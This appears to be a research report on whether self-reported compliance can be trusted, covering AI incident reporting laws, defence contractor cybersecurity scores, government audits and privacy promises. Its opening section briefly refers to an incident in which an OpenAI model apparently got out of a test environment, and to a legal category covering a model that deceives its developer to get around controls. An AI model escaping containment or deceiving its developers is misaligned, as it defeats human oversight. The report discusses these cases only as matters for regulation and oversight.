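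The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. KQED concluded that California's law did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, because the law covers only very serious harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is a little less clear. One of its four categories requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the state's Attorney General could argue that the exception didn't apply, but would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

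New York gives companies less time to decide. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company can't wait to finish its investigation before reporting. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but the law lets companies amend them.

The rules are also meant to improve detection. Both states let members of the public report incidents, and California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must monitor outside sources, including the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report problems.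 The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 for these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Neither state will publish enough for outsiders to compare companies. Both exempt incident reports from public records laws, which may encourage candour, and both will publish only anonymised totals. If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether 2026 was safe, whether companies missed incidents, or whether companies decided none met the definition. The regulators will know which companies reported, so they can at least ask why a large developer has filed nothing.

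### Public incident databases

Public databases name companies and include events that are much less serious. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on press coverage. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both can include incidents that the company hasn't reported, but they depend on someone finding out and a journalist covering the story. A chatbot that insults a customer may therefore be listed, while a model that escapes a test environment won't be unless the developer or a victim discloses it. Well-known companies are also likely to appear more often than obscure ones with worse products.

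A regulator can learn more by comparing an incident database with companies' confidential reports than from either alone. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, and an independently compiled database lists 30 of the same kind, 12 of which the companies also reported. The companies reported 40% of the incidents in the database. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). This estimate will be too low if serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are. It also requires the two sources to use similar definitions, and with only a handful of frontier incidents a year, the margin of error would be very large.

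### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that a company detected and kept to itself, but not incidents that nobody noticed. In the formula, they raise the share reported but not the share detected. The newsletter attacksurfaceai relayed an anonymous claim by an OpenAI insider that incidents related to the Hugging Face one "have been happening for a while". OpenAI's technical report describes unexpected activity before July, which supports part of the claim but doesn't confirm all of it.

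The number of whistleblower reports is even harder to interpret than the number of incidents. A company with a trusted channel for complaints may receive more of them than one whose staff are afraid to speak, and a single angry employee can file several. Rewards, such as those under the False Claims Act, also change the count. From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of the reports employees make under SB 53, but these too will be anonymised.

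The content of a report is more useful than the number of reports. An employee who can name the date of a test, the model and the system that failed gives an investigator specific logs to request and makes it harder for the company to answer with a general description of its policies. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a model get out of its test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

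## How often did cybersecurity self-assessments match what inspectors found?

Several governments have asked organisations to rate their own cybersecurity, then sent inspectors to check. The results are a useful guide to AI companies' self-reports because they also concern technical controls that only insiders can see. However, most of these organisations had to report under a contract or a government rule, so they may have answered more carefully than a company that has only signed a pledge.

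The overstatement rate depends on whether inspectors count organisations or claims. If ten organisations each claim to have ten controls, and five of those organisations are wrong about one control each, then half of the organisations overstated their compliance but only 5% of the claims were false.

### How American defence contractors score themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The requirements are a condition of the contract, so a company can avoid them only by not taking the work. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department had until then relied on bidders'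 own statements that they met the requirements, and its assessors had verified some of these statements.

From late 2020, contractors also had to give the department a score. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it hasn't met. Failing to limit who can log in costs five points because it exposes the whole network. Failing to encrypt sensitive information on phones costs three, because the damage would mostly stay on the phones.

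The lowest possible score is -203. A company that met none of the 110 requirements would lose 313 points from a starting score of 110: 210 on the 42 requirements worth five points each, 42 on the 14 worth three, 51 on the 51 worth one, and ten on the two with their own scale. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no deduction because an assessor can't score a company that doesn't have one.

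The method generally gives no credit for partial work. A company three-quarters of the way through introducing a control usually loses the same points as one that hasn't started, even if it has a plan and a completion date. The main exceptions are encryption and multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password). An optimistic manager could therefore greatly overestimate a score without inventing anything.

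The department rated its confidence in these scores as "Low" because contractors had scored themselves. It had two stronger checks. In a Medium assessment, trained government staff read the company's security plan and judged whether the measures it described would meet each requirement. In a High assessment, they also looked for evidence that the measures existed, such as recent scan results or a demonstration of multi-factor authentication.

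### What the government found when it checked

In 2019, before the scores existed, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more and assessed the security controls of nine. It found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. The inspectors didn't choose the companies at random, and nine is too few to give a national rate.

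The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a government team, has since done most of the checking. Its director, John Ellis, said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors it assessed over three years had failed to implement basic controls and had to agree to a plan for fixing them (README, *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, published by the security company Synack). David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, also said in 2022 that most vendors failed (Government Executive, *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities*, 2022).

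The 75% is a failure rate, not an overstatement rate. A contractor that gave itself a score of 60 had already admitted that it fell short. If an inspector also gave it a 60, the contractor would fail the assessment even though its self-report was accurate. Measuring overstatement requires comparing each contractor's own score with the inspector's.

The Net Effect (2022) reports secondhand that, among contractors that had been through a Medium assessment by then, the average self-assessed score was 56 and the average after the government's review was -58. On average, the companies had acknowledged shortcomings worth 54 points, while the reviewers found shortcomings worth 168.

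Some of that 114-point gap could come from poor paperwork. A Medium assessment tests the written plan, so a company with good security would lose points for a badly written plan, and a company with an excellent plan that nobody follows would still do well. A High assessment would distinguish these cases, but both averages come only from Medium assessments.

Contractors also changed their scores when they learned that someone might check them, as a simple model of deterrence would predict. On 1 March 2022 the assessment centre announced that it would begin Medium assessments. Over the next four months, 156 contractors lowered their scores by more than 100 points, and one went from a perfect 110 to -203. Outsiders can't calculate what share of contractors this was without knowing how many had posted scores. These contractors found the errors on their own and could have done so earlier, so their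 original scores probably reflected guesswork or wishful thinking more than a lack of expertise.

The requirements that contractors failed most often suggest how the errors arise. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a presentation by two of the centre's staff (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists ten, with encryption first and multi-factor authentication second. The encryption rule is easy to misread. It requires a product that has passed a formal government validation, so a company with strong but unvalidated encryption might sincerely claim to comply. Most of the other eight are tasks that staff have to keep doing, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, reviewing logs and testing the incident response plan. A company may have done these once and then let them lapse.

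These results are not a reliable estimate of the rate for all contractors. The department's method lists the importance of a programme as one reason to assess a contractor more or less often than usual, so the companies it visited may differ from the rest. It also made very few visits. At a rate of 220 assessments every three years, inspecting the roughly 80,000 companies that hold sensitive information would take more than a thousand years.

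### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

The best-documented case of overstatement concerns MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, close to perfect. In May 2022 it hired an outside consultant to look for gaps in its security, according to JD Supra. The consultant told the company in July that its true score was -142, 246 points lower.

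MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts in its March 2025 settlement.

The company's delay in correcting its score is more damaging than the original score. In 2021 someone at the company might have misunderstood the requirements, but the misunderstanding would have had to be very large, because the consultant found that 78% of the required measures were missing, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. From July 2022, however, the company knew that the score on the government's system was wrong. It also had no complete written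 security plan for its systems until January 2021, although the whole scoring method depends on having one.

A consultant working for MORSECORP, rather than a government inspector, found the company's true score. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants they audited underreported pollution, but MORSECORP wanted a private diagnosis, so an inflated score would have been useless to it. A consultant who also sells repairs may even have a reason to be harsh. Companies can therefore get an honest assessment when they want one, but the result stays inside the company unless someone there reports it. In this case, a whistleblower sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

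The second case started with a routine government check. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. The assessment centre reviewed the company in 2024 and found a score of -170, according to the security vendor Petronella Technology Group. LOGZONE settled for $507,144. *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026), by Summit 7, also a vendor, describes this as the first such settlement that didn't begin with a whistleblower.

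The two cases show that a contractor's self-assessed score can be wrong by almost the full range of the scale. They don't show how often this happens, since cases reach the courts only after someone has found a problem. Foley & Lardner noted that nothing in the MORSECORP settlement indicated that anyone had stolen data. Counting incidents would therefore not have revealed that the company lacked most of the required protections.

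The cases also show that the department's own inspections could do little to deter misreporting. With about 73 inspections a year among 80,000 companies, a company's chance of a visit in any year was below 0.1%. If a visit led to a $4.6 million settlement, the expected cost of leaving a score uncorrected would be about $4,200 a year from inspections alone, though whistleblowers raise the risk of being caught.

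### The move to outside assessors, and the pause

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 in response to the inspector general's findings and simplified it in 2024. In the version McKeown outlined, about 140,000 companies with less sensitive information would assess themselves each year, and a senior executive would sign the result. About half of the 80,000 companies with more sensitive information would need a certificate from a private assessment firm. About 500 companies doing the most sensitive work would also face government assessors.

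Using private firms addresses the shortage of inspectors but again raises the question of who checks them. README described early worries about the body that would approve assessment firms, because some of its funding came from companies that planned to apply. Pentagon auditors later examined 11 approved firms and found that the department and the approval body had not verified everything they should have, according to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The department could waive the assessment requirement for particular contracts, but GAO thought frequent waivers would undermine the scheme's purpose.

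On 13 July the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments a common condition of contracts from 10 November 2026. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers must remove the requirement for outside assessments from both existing and new contracts, and for now may require only self-assessments. The government says it will carry out selected assessments of its own.

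The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked the industry for its views. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that, according to the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, over half of the respondents supported the pause. She also wanted the scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of certificates, but it applies at least as strongly to self-assessments. MORSECORP's score of 104, for example, stood for 29 months. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October.

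### Higher scores and less confidence in them

The latest self-assessed scores come from a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026, two months before the pause. Merrill Research conducted it for CyberSheath, a vendor that sells help with defence cybersecurity rules and so benefits when contractors feel unsure of themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), the average score was 51, up from 33 in 2025 and the highest in the survey's five years. Yet only 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

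These figures cover fewer companies than the headline suggests. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, according to MeriTalk (2026), and only those companies were asked the confidence question. About 130 of these roughly 200 companies felt confident.

Confidence could have fallen even if the scores were no less accurate. Outside assessments were due in November, which gave contractors a new reason to check their own claims, and checking closely tends to make people less sure. The 94% who were confident in 2024 may not have checked. If so, the pause will have removed one of the main reasons for doubt without improving the scores. David Schneer, Merrill's head, called the gap between rising scores and falling confidence the survey's most striking finding and said that measuring progress requires looking beyond the reported score.

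The survey's average score was 33 in 2025 and zero or below in every earlier edition. Yet the contractors that the government reviewed in 2022 had officially given themselves an average of 56. Perhaps companies are more candid with a pollster than with a customer. The two groups were different companies, so the comparison can only suggest this, but a regulator could test it by comparing the same companies' survey answers with their official scores.

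The survey also fits poorly with the department's reason for the pause. Among respondents, 53% thought their compliance budget was about right, 24% thought it was more than enough, and 90% wanted a legal minimum standard for contractors. But small firms may have felt the cost more, and the sample would not have included companies that had already left defence work.

### Australian government bodies

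Since 2013, Australian government departments and agencies have had to implement four security controls, known as the Top Four, and assess themselves every year. They must allow only approved programs to run, patch applications, patch operating systems, and restrict administrator accounts. Each body reports to its minister and to the Attorney-General's Department, which administers the rules. The independent Australian National Audit Office has checked some of these bodies.

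In its 2017–18 audit, the Australian National Audit Office chose three bodies for the sensitivity of the information they held and compared their self-assessments with its own tests. The Treasury had accurately reported that it met all four requirements. Geoscience Australia, the national earth-science agency, had accurately reported that it met none. The National Archives had wrongly reported that it met two of the four.

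Two of the three bodies reported accurately, which sounds better than the American results, but that count includes Geoscience Australia, which admitted failing. An overstatement rate covers only claims of compliance. The Treasury and the National Archives made eight such claims between them, and two (25%) were false. Counted by body, one of the two that claimed to meet the requirements was wrong.

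The audit office did not treat the National Archives' mistake as dishonest. The bodies had no test plans or grading guides, and the office warned that the government's model for rating cybersecurity could lead them to overstate their compliance by accident. It recommended a programme to verify what they reported, and the Attorney-General's Department agreed "in principle".

The Australian National Audit Office returned to the subject in 2020–21, examining seven bodies against the Top Four controls. None had fully implemented all four, though three had claimed to have fully implemented at least one. The Future Fund, which manages government investments, was right about both of the controls it claimed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet incorrectly claimed to have fully implemented restrictions on administrators' accounts, and the Attorney-General's Department, which ran the reporting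 scheme, made the same mistake about updating its operating systems.

Two of the three bodies that had claimed full implementation of a control were each wrong about one. Between 20% and 50% of the claims were false, depending on how many controls the two departments had claimed. Across both audits, four of the 12 to 18 claims were false, or 22% to 33%. Three of the five bodies that claimed full implementation of any control made at least one false claim.

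These numbers are very small, and the office didn't choose the bodies at random. Some of its later audits also confirmed what the bodies had reported, so two in three may not be the usual rate. But the bodies had less to gain from a false report than a defence contractor, because misleading a minister wouldn't win them a contract. If about a quarter of their claims were still wrong, misunderstanding and thin checking are probably enough to cause a good deal of error.

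According to the 2020–21 report, 72% of bodies reported in 2018–19 that they had not fully implemented the government's cybersecurity policy, so 28% reported that they had. In the office's audits since 2014, 24% of bodies had complied with the Top Four. The similarity of these figures is not good evidence that the self-reports were accurate, because the figures measure different things. The 28% covers all bodies that reported in a single year, under a newly revised policy that asked them to consider other measures as well as the Top Four. The 24% covers only bodies that the office chose to audit, over about six years and mostly under the older rules. The office also audited only about 20 bodies, so even if it had drawn them at random, a result of 24% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 45%.

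Similar totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If 28 of 100 bodies claim to comply, but 14 of those claims are false and ten other bodies comply without realising it, then 24 bodies actually comply. The claimed and actual rates differ by only four points, although half of the claims are wrong. Finding these errors requires checking the same bodies on the same controls.

After two audits, the government still had no process for verifying self-assessments. In 2021 the office recommended that the Attorney-General's Department obtain some assurance that the results were accurate, and the department again agreed in principle. The department and the other agencies involved chose not to publish each body's results for fear of helping attackers, so outsiders could not check them.

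### British departments under GovAssure

For years, UK central government departments rated their own security in an annual return to the Cabinet Office. In 2023 the government replaced this scheme with GovAssure, which is compulsory for the departments it covers. Each department still assesses its own critical systems, using a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, but independent reviewers then examine the assessment.

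The National Audit Office described the first results in its January 2025 report on government cyber resilience. Reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring it for attacks and planning how to respond to them. These resemble the recurring tasks that American contractors most often failed.

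The reviewers looked at critical systems, so the results don't describe departments' ordinary ones, which may well get less attention. The results also don't give a clear rate of overstatement, because the old returns asked different questions about whole departments, and there seems to be no published comparison of a department's answers with the reviewers' findings on the same system. But the findings do show that years of annual self-assessment had left the government without a reliable view of its own weaknesses. The audit office also reported that departments were using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack.

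GovAssure still starts with a self-assessment, so it is well suited to measuring overstatement. The Cabinet Office could publish how often reviewers disagreed with departments on each control, without naming any department or system, and use those rates to estimate how far to trust departments not yet reviewed.

### Voluntary codes for connected devices and software

Two voluntary cybersecurity codes are more like the AI commitments, but there is less evidence about them. In October 2018, the UK government published a code of practice for makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. One of its 13 guidelines was to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how security researchers can report a flaw and what the company will do about it. HP and Centrica Hive were the first companies to commit publicly to the code.

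The code did not require companies to report on themselves, but anyone can look for a disclosure policy on a company's website. The consultancy Copper Horse did so every year for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. In 2018 it checked more than 300 device makers worldwide and found a policy at fewer than 10% of them. The share rose to about 13% in 2019, 19% in 2020, 22% in 2021 and 27% in 2022.

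These counts give an adoption rate that doesn't rely on self-reporting, but they measure only whether a company has a policy on paper. Most of the companies had never signed the code, so they broke no promise by lacking a policy, and the counts can't show how often companies overstated their compliance. The counts also can't show that the code caused the increase, because makers faced similar pressure from other countries and from their customers.

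Still, the count showed the government that after four years nearly three-quarters of companies did not tell people how to report security problems, though doing so costs very little. Ministers had concluded by 2020 that they needed a law. Since April 2024, makers of connected devices sold in the UK have had to provide this information.

The American counterpart is the Secure by Design pledge, which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched in May 2024. It began with 68 software companies and later had more than 250 signatories. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and more customers installing security updates. CISA encouraged them to publish their progress, but nobody was responsible for checking it.

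Under most of the goals, a company commits to measurable progress from a starting point it sets itself. If 10% of its customers use multi-factor authentication and the share rises to 12%, it has kept its promise. A company that started at 95% might find it hard to show progress, and would look worse. A signatory can also choose which products to describe. An outsider would usually need the company's own data to dispute its report.

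Researchers could check progress on two of the goals using public evidence. Signatories promised to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and a researcher could count how many did, as Copper Horse did. They also promised to fill in certain technical fields whenever they record a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyone could download a company's records from the year before and the year after it signed and calculate how many were complete. The same records exist for companies that never signed, so a researcher could also test whether signing made a difference. For the other goals, the public has little beyond the signatories' progress reports, and measuring how often those reports overstate compliance would require an auditor.

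The table sets out the rates that the evidence supports. Where it gives none, the self-reports may have been accurate or badly wrong.

| Scheme | Status, and who reported | Who checked, and how they chose cases | What they found | Overstatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors | Contractual; the companies scored themselves | Government assessors; not a random sample | Average score of 56 fell to -58; three-quarters of 220 failed | Not known; the average overstatement was 114 points |
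| MORSECORP | Contractual; the company | Its own consultant; a whistleblower then sued | 104 reported, -142 found | One case, so no rate |
| LOGZONE | Contractual; the company | Government assessors | 110 reported, -170 found | One case, so no rate |
| Australian bodies, 2017–18 | Mandatory; the bodies | National audit office; three bodies with sensitive information | Two of three had reported accurately | 25% of claims (two of eight) |
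| Australian bodies, 2020–21 | Mandatory; the bodies | National audit office; seven selected bodies | Two of the three that claimed a control were wrong about one | 20% to 50% of claims |
| UK departments (GovAssure) | Mandatory; the departments | Independent reviewers; 58 critical systems | Significant gaps in basic controls | Not known |
| UK consumer device code | Voluntary; no self-reports required | Consultancy's yearly count of device makers worldwide | Disclosure policies rose from under 10% in 2018 to about 27% in 2022 | Does not apply |
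| US Secure by Design pledge | Voluntary; companies published their own progress | Nobody | Nothing to compare with the companies' reports | Not known |

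## How often did privacy promises match practice?

Privacy promises are easier to check than cybersecurity scores because companies publish them on websites that anyone can read. Researchers have checked thousands of companies this way. But most researchers compared a company's claim to follow a code with the wording of its privacy policy, and only a few measured where people's data went.

### The Safe Harbor count

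EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it less well. From 2000, American companies could receive such data under the Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme negotiated by the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce. Each member published a privacy policy committing it to seven principles, such as letting people see the data held about them, and declared to the department every year that it complied. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

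The department kept a public list of members, and in October 2008 it said nearly 1,700 organisations had certified. That month Connolly downloaded the list and checked every entry for *The US Safe Harbor* (2008). He directed Galexia, an Australian consultancy, and later described himself as a privacy advocate, so he had a view about the scheme. But he worked from public records and published each step of the count.

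| Step | Removed | Left | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | – | 1,597 | Fact |
| Duplicates, a test file and organisations with no EU data | 26 | 1,571 | Fact |
| Members whose certification had lapsed | 462 | 1,109 | Fact |
| Privacy policy out of reach, or silent about the Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 | Fact |
| Policy gave no proper information about who would settle complaints | 279 | 646 | Mostly fact, with some interpretation of the wording |
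| Complaints went to costly arbitrators | 107 | 539 | Judgement |
| False or outdated claims about private privacy schemes | 34 | 505 | Fact |
| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 | 354 | Partly judgement |
| Unauthorised seals, or claims that a government had certified the company | 6 | 348 | Partly judgement |

The number of organisations each step removes depends on the order of the steps. For instance, 209 organisations had chosen the costly arbitrators, but 102 of them had already failed an earlier test.

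The rules required a "readily available and affordable" way to settle complaints. Connolly rejected two arbitration services, one of which charged $120 to $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and an administration fee of more than $900. The cheapest case would have cost about $1,400, which few people would pay to complain about junk mail. None of the companies told customers the full cost. However, the rules set no price limit, and another reviewer might have passed a company that paid most of the bill.

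Connolly had grounds for excluding the 151 companies that didn't publish their policies, because the European Commission had already decided that posting a policy on an internal network was not enough. The exclusion is still debatable, since some of these companies may have held only employees' data and shown the policy to staff.

Without those two exclusions, as many as 606 of the 1,109 current members would have passed, or 55% instead of 31%. Even on this more generous count, at least 45% of the companies that had certified their compliance fell short. Connolly examined only the enforcement principle, one of seven, so the share that met all seven was probably lower.

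Only 54 of the 348 had memberships that covered all kinds of data. That was 3% of the list, the figure Connolly gave, and 5% of current members. The rules let a company limit its membership to, say, employee records, so the other 294 broke no promise by doing so. The figure of 54 helps show how much the scheme protected people, but it isn't a compliance rate.

### False claims of membership

Connolly also counted organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. The 2008 study found 206, which Connolly later gave as 208. In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, evidence to a European Parliament committee, Connolly (2013) reported 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013.

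The number of false claims doubled in five years, but membership nearly tripled, from 1,109 to 3,246 on the official list. If every current member advertised its membership, false claims fell from about 16% to about 12% of all claims. Connolly put the rate at one in seven and said it had stayed at that level for years. He also put membership at under 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

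Many false claims of Safe Harbour membership probably began as neglect. The European Commission's *On the Functioning of the Safe Harbour* (2013) reports that some came from companies that had never joined and others from members that had failed to renew. It adds that most of the FTC's cases involved lapsed members. But 112 of the 206 claims in 2008 had been false for more than a year. By 2013 the organisations making false claims included household names, and Connolly said that giving the lists to the authorities had made little difference. A company that leaves a false claim up after a warning can't blame forgetfulness, but it is unclear which companies were warned.

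Some things had improved by 2013. More than 90% of members had a public privacy policy, compared with about three-quarters of the organisations on the 2008 list, although that list included lapsed members. More than 80% gave basic information about the Safe Harbor or linked to its website. More than 30% of members still didn't say who would settle a complaint.

### What official reviewers checked

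The European Commission's reviews reached similar conclusions from smaller samples. *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, by the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, reports that a 2001 study for the Commission found shortcomings in "virtually every single adherent". The Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004) examined the policies of a random 10% of about 400 members and found that relatively few reflected all seven principles.

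The Commission's staff audited no company in 2004, because audits were slow and expensive and the staff had no power to require them. They suggested that the absence of complaints might be some sign of compliance. In 2013, however, the Commission wrote that a lack of complaints didn't show whether the scheme was working. A panel of European regulators had received only four complaints in 13 years, and few people seem to have known it existed.

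According to the 2004 review, many failings came from confusion about the rules, not necessarily from bad faith. Connolly's findings fit this, since many of the faulty policies in 2008 used the same template, which told customers to contact their local data protection authority without naming an independent body. But the review also noted that clearer promises exposed a company to more legal risk. A vague policy could therefore be a mistake or a precaution, and reviewers couldn't tell which from the text.

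The Department of Commerce had begun to read policies more carefully by 2013. It asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their applications or policies in 2010, and 56% in the first eight and a half months of 2013. It rejected 6% of first-time applicants in 2010 and 12% in 2013. Weaker applicants could explain these increases, but stricter review is more likely, especially as the Commission had been asking for it. Yet the department never fully evaluated what members did with data, and it seems never to have removed a member from the list because of a compliance problem it had found itself.

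The FTC brought ten cases over Safe Harbor promises between 2009 and 2012, including ones against Google, Facebook and Myspace. Connolly noted that the six 2009 cases that followed Galexia's research involved small companies and brought no real sanctions. With 206 known false claims, six cases meant about a 3% chance of enforcement. The FTC settled with another 12 companies in January 2014, including three American football teams, over claims that they held current certificates.

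### Checks under the successor schemes

According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Commission recommended in 2013 that US authorities investigate a percentage of certified companies without waiting for complaints, and that they look beyond formal requirements. The EU's highest court struck down the Safe Harbor in October 2015, before anyone could see how well such a reform worked. The court's main concern was US intelligence agencies' access to data.

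The Privacy Shield replaced the Safe Harbor in 2016 and added more checks. By 2019 the Department of Commerce was examining 30 randomly chosen members a month and searching for false claims of membership every quarter. The Commission's review that year found that the monthly checks mostly covered formalities, and that the searches covered only companies that had joined or applied, so they would miss a company that claimed membership without ever applying. In July 2020 the court struck down this scheme too, again over surveillance.

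The Data Privacy Framework followed in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. A company may not advertise its membership until the department has reviewed its application and added it to the list. The department also promises random checks that a member's contact point responds, its privacy policy is available and complete, and its complaints body exists. These checks could catch most of the faults that Connolly counted, but not a company that ignores its own privacy policy.

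### The FTC's website surveys

The FTC tried to measure privacy promises before the Safe Harbor existed. In March 1998, 40 of its staff spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 American websites for statements about personal data, much as regulators do in today's sweeps. In the main sample of 674 commercial sites, the FTC found that 92% collected personal information, but only 14% said anything about how they handled it and about 2% had a comprehensive policy. Of 212 sites aimed at children, 89% collected personal information from them and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over the collection.

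The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) repeated the exercise more carefully. The FTC drew a random sample of 335 sites from those with at least 39,000 visitors a month and separately examined 91 of the 100 busiest. One group of staff collected every privacy statement, another tested the sites for cookies (small files that can track a visitor), and a third assessed the statements against four principles: notice, choice, access and security.

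By then 88% of the random sample had at least one privacy statement, up from 14% in 1998. Some of that rise may reflect a difference in samples, because the 1998 sample was meant to represent all commercial sites, including tiny ones. Among the busiest sites, where the two samples were more alike, the share rose from 71% to 100%.

Many of these statements contained very little. The FTC counted a line such as "This is a secure order form" as a privacy statement. Of the sites that collected identifying information, only 20% addressed all four principles, and 41% met the standard for notice and choice. Even these figures reflect lenient scoring, because a site could earn credit for access by letting people change their email address, whatever other data it held about them.

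The FTC's 20% figure is based on what sites promised, not on whether they protected people's data. Only the cookie test recorded what happened when a member of staff visited a site. Other companies tried to place cookies on visitors' computers at 57% of the sites in the random sample, and only 22% of those sites mentioned it, so about 44% of the sample allowed this without disclosing it. Among the busiest sites, 78% allowed it, and about half of those disclosed it. A site that said nothing had not necessarily lied, but people who read its privacy policy would not have learned about an important way it exposed them to tracking.

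The 1998 survey led the FTC to ask for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one that year. For adults, the FTC gave the industry more time. After the 2000 survey, it voted three to two to ask Congress for a general online privacy law because companies' own efforts had fallen short. Congress had not passed one by the time the chairman, Robert Pitofsky, left office, according to eWeek's *FTC's Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*. His successor, Timothy Muris, preferred to enforce existing laws and planned to increase consumer privacy resources by half, CBS News (2001) reported. The surveys gave the regulator solid numbers on compliance but didn't settle how much was enough.

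### Did a privacy seal mean anything?

The FTC had hoped that privacy seals would provide the missing enforcement. A company paid an organisation such as TRUSTe to review its privacy practices and could display a seal on its website if it passed. In the 2000 survey, sites with seals made fuller promises, with 52% of the 27 in the random sample addressing all four principles, compared with 20% overall.

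Fuller promises didn't necessarily mean better conduct. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) starts from the premise that a seal gives people a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. If a seal is easy to get, this may not hold, because a dubious site has more to gain from looking respectable.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared more than 500,000 popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered on an isolated virtual computer and looked for spyware. The data marked 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe seals as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman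 compared only complex commercial sites. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter rival of TRUSTe, did somewhat better than uncertified ones.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week to a test address, but its policy allowed it to share addresses with others. The site may have kept its promises, so the result partly reflects how strict TRUSTe's rules were. Nearly 95% of the certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

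TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's results, since a company can improve its policy to pass and still be worse than the average site. Edelman also counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

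At least one company violated its own privacy policy. TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004 and cleared it, but a lawsuit by New York's Attorney General later revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. Reading the policy alone would not have exposed the violation.

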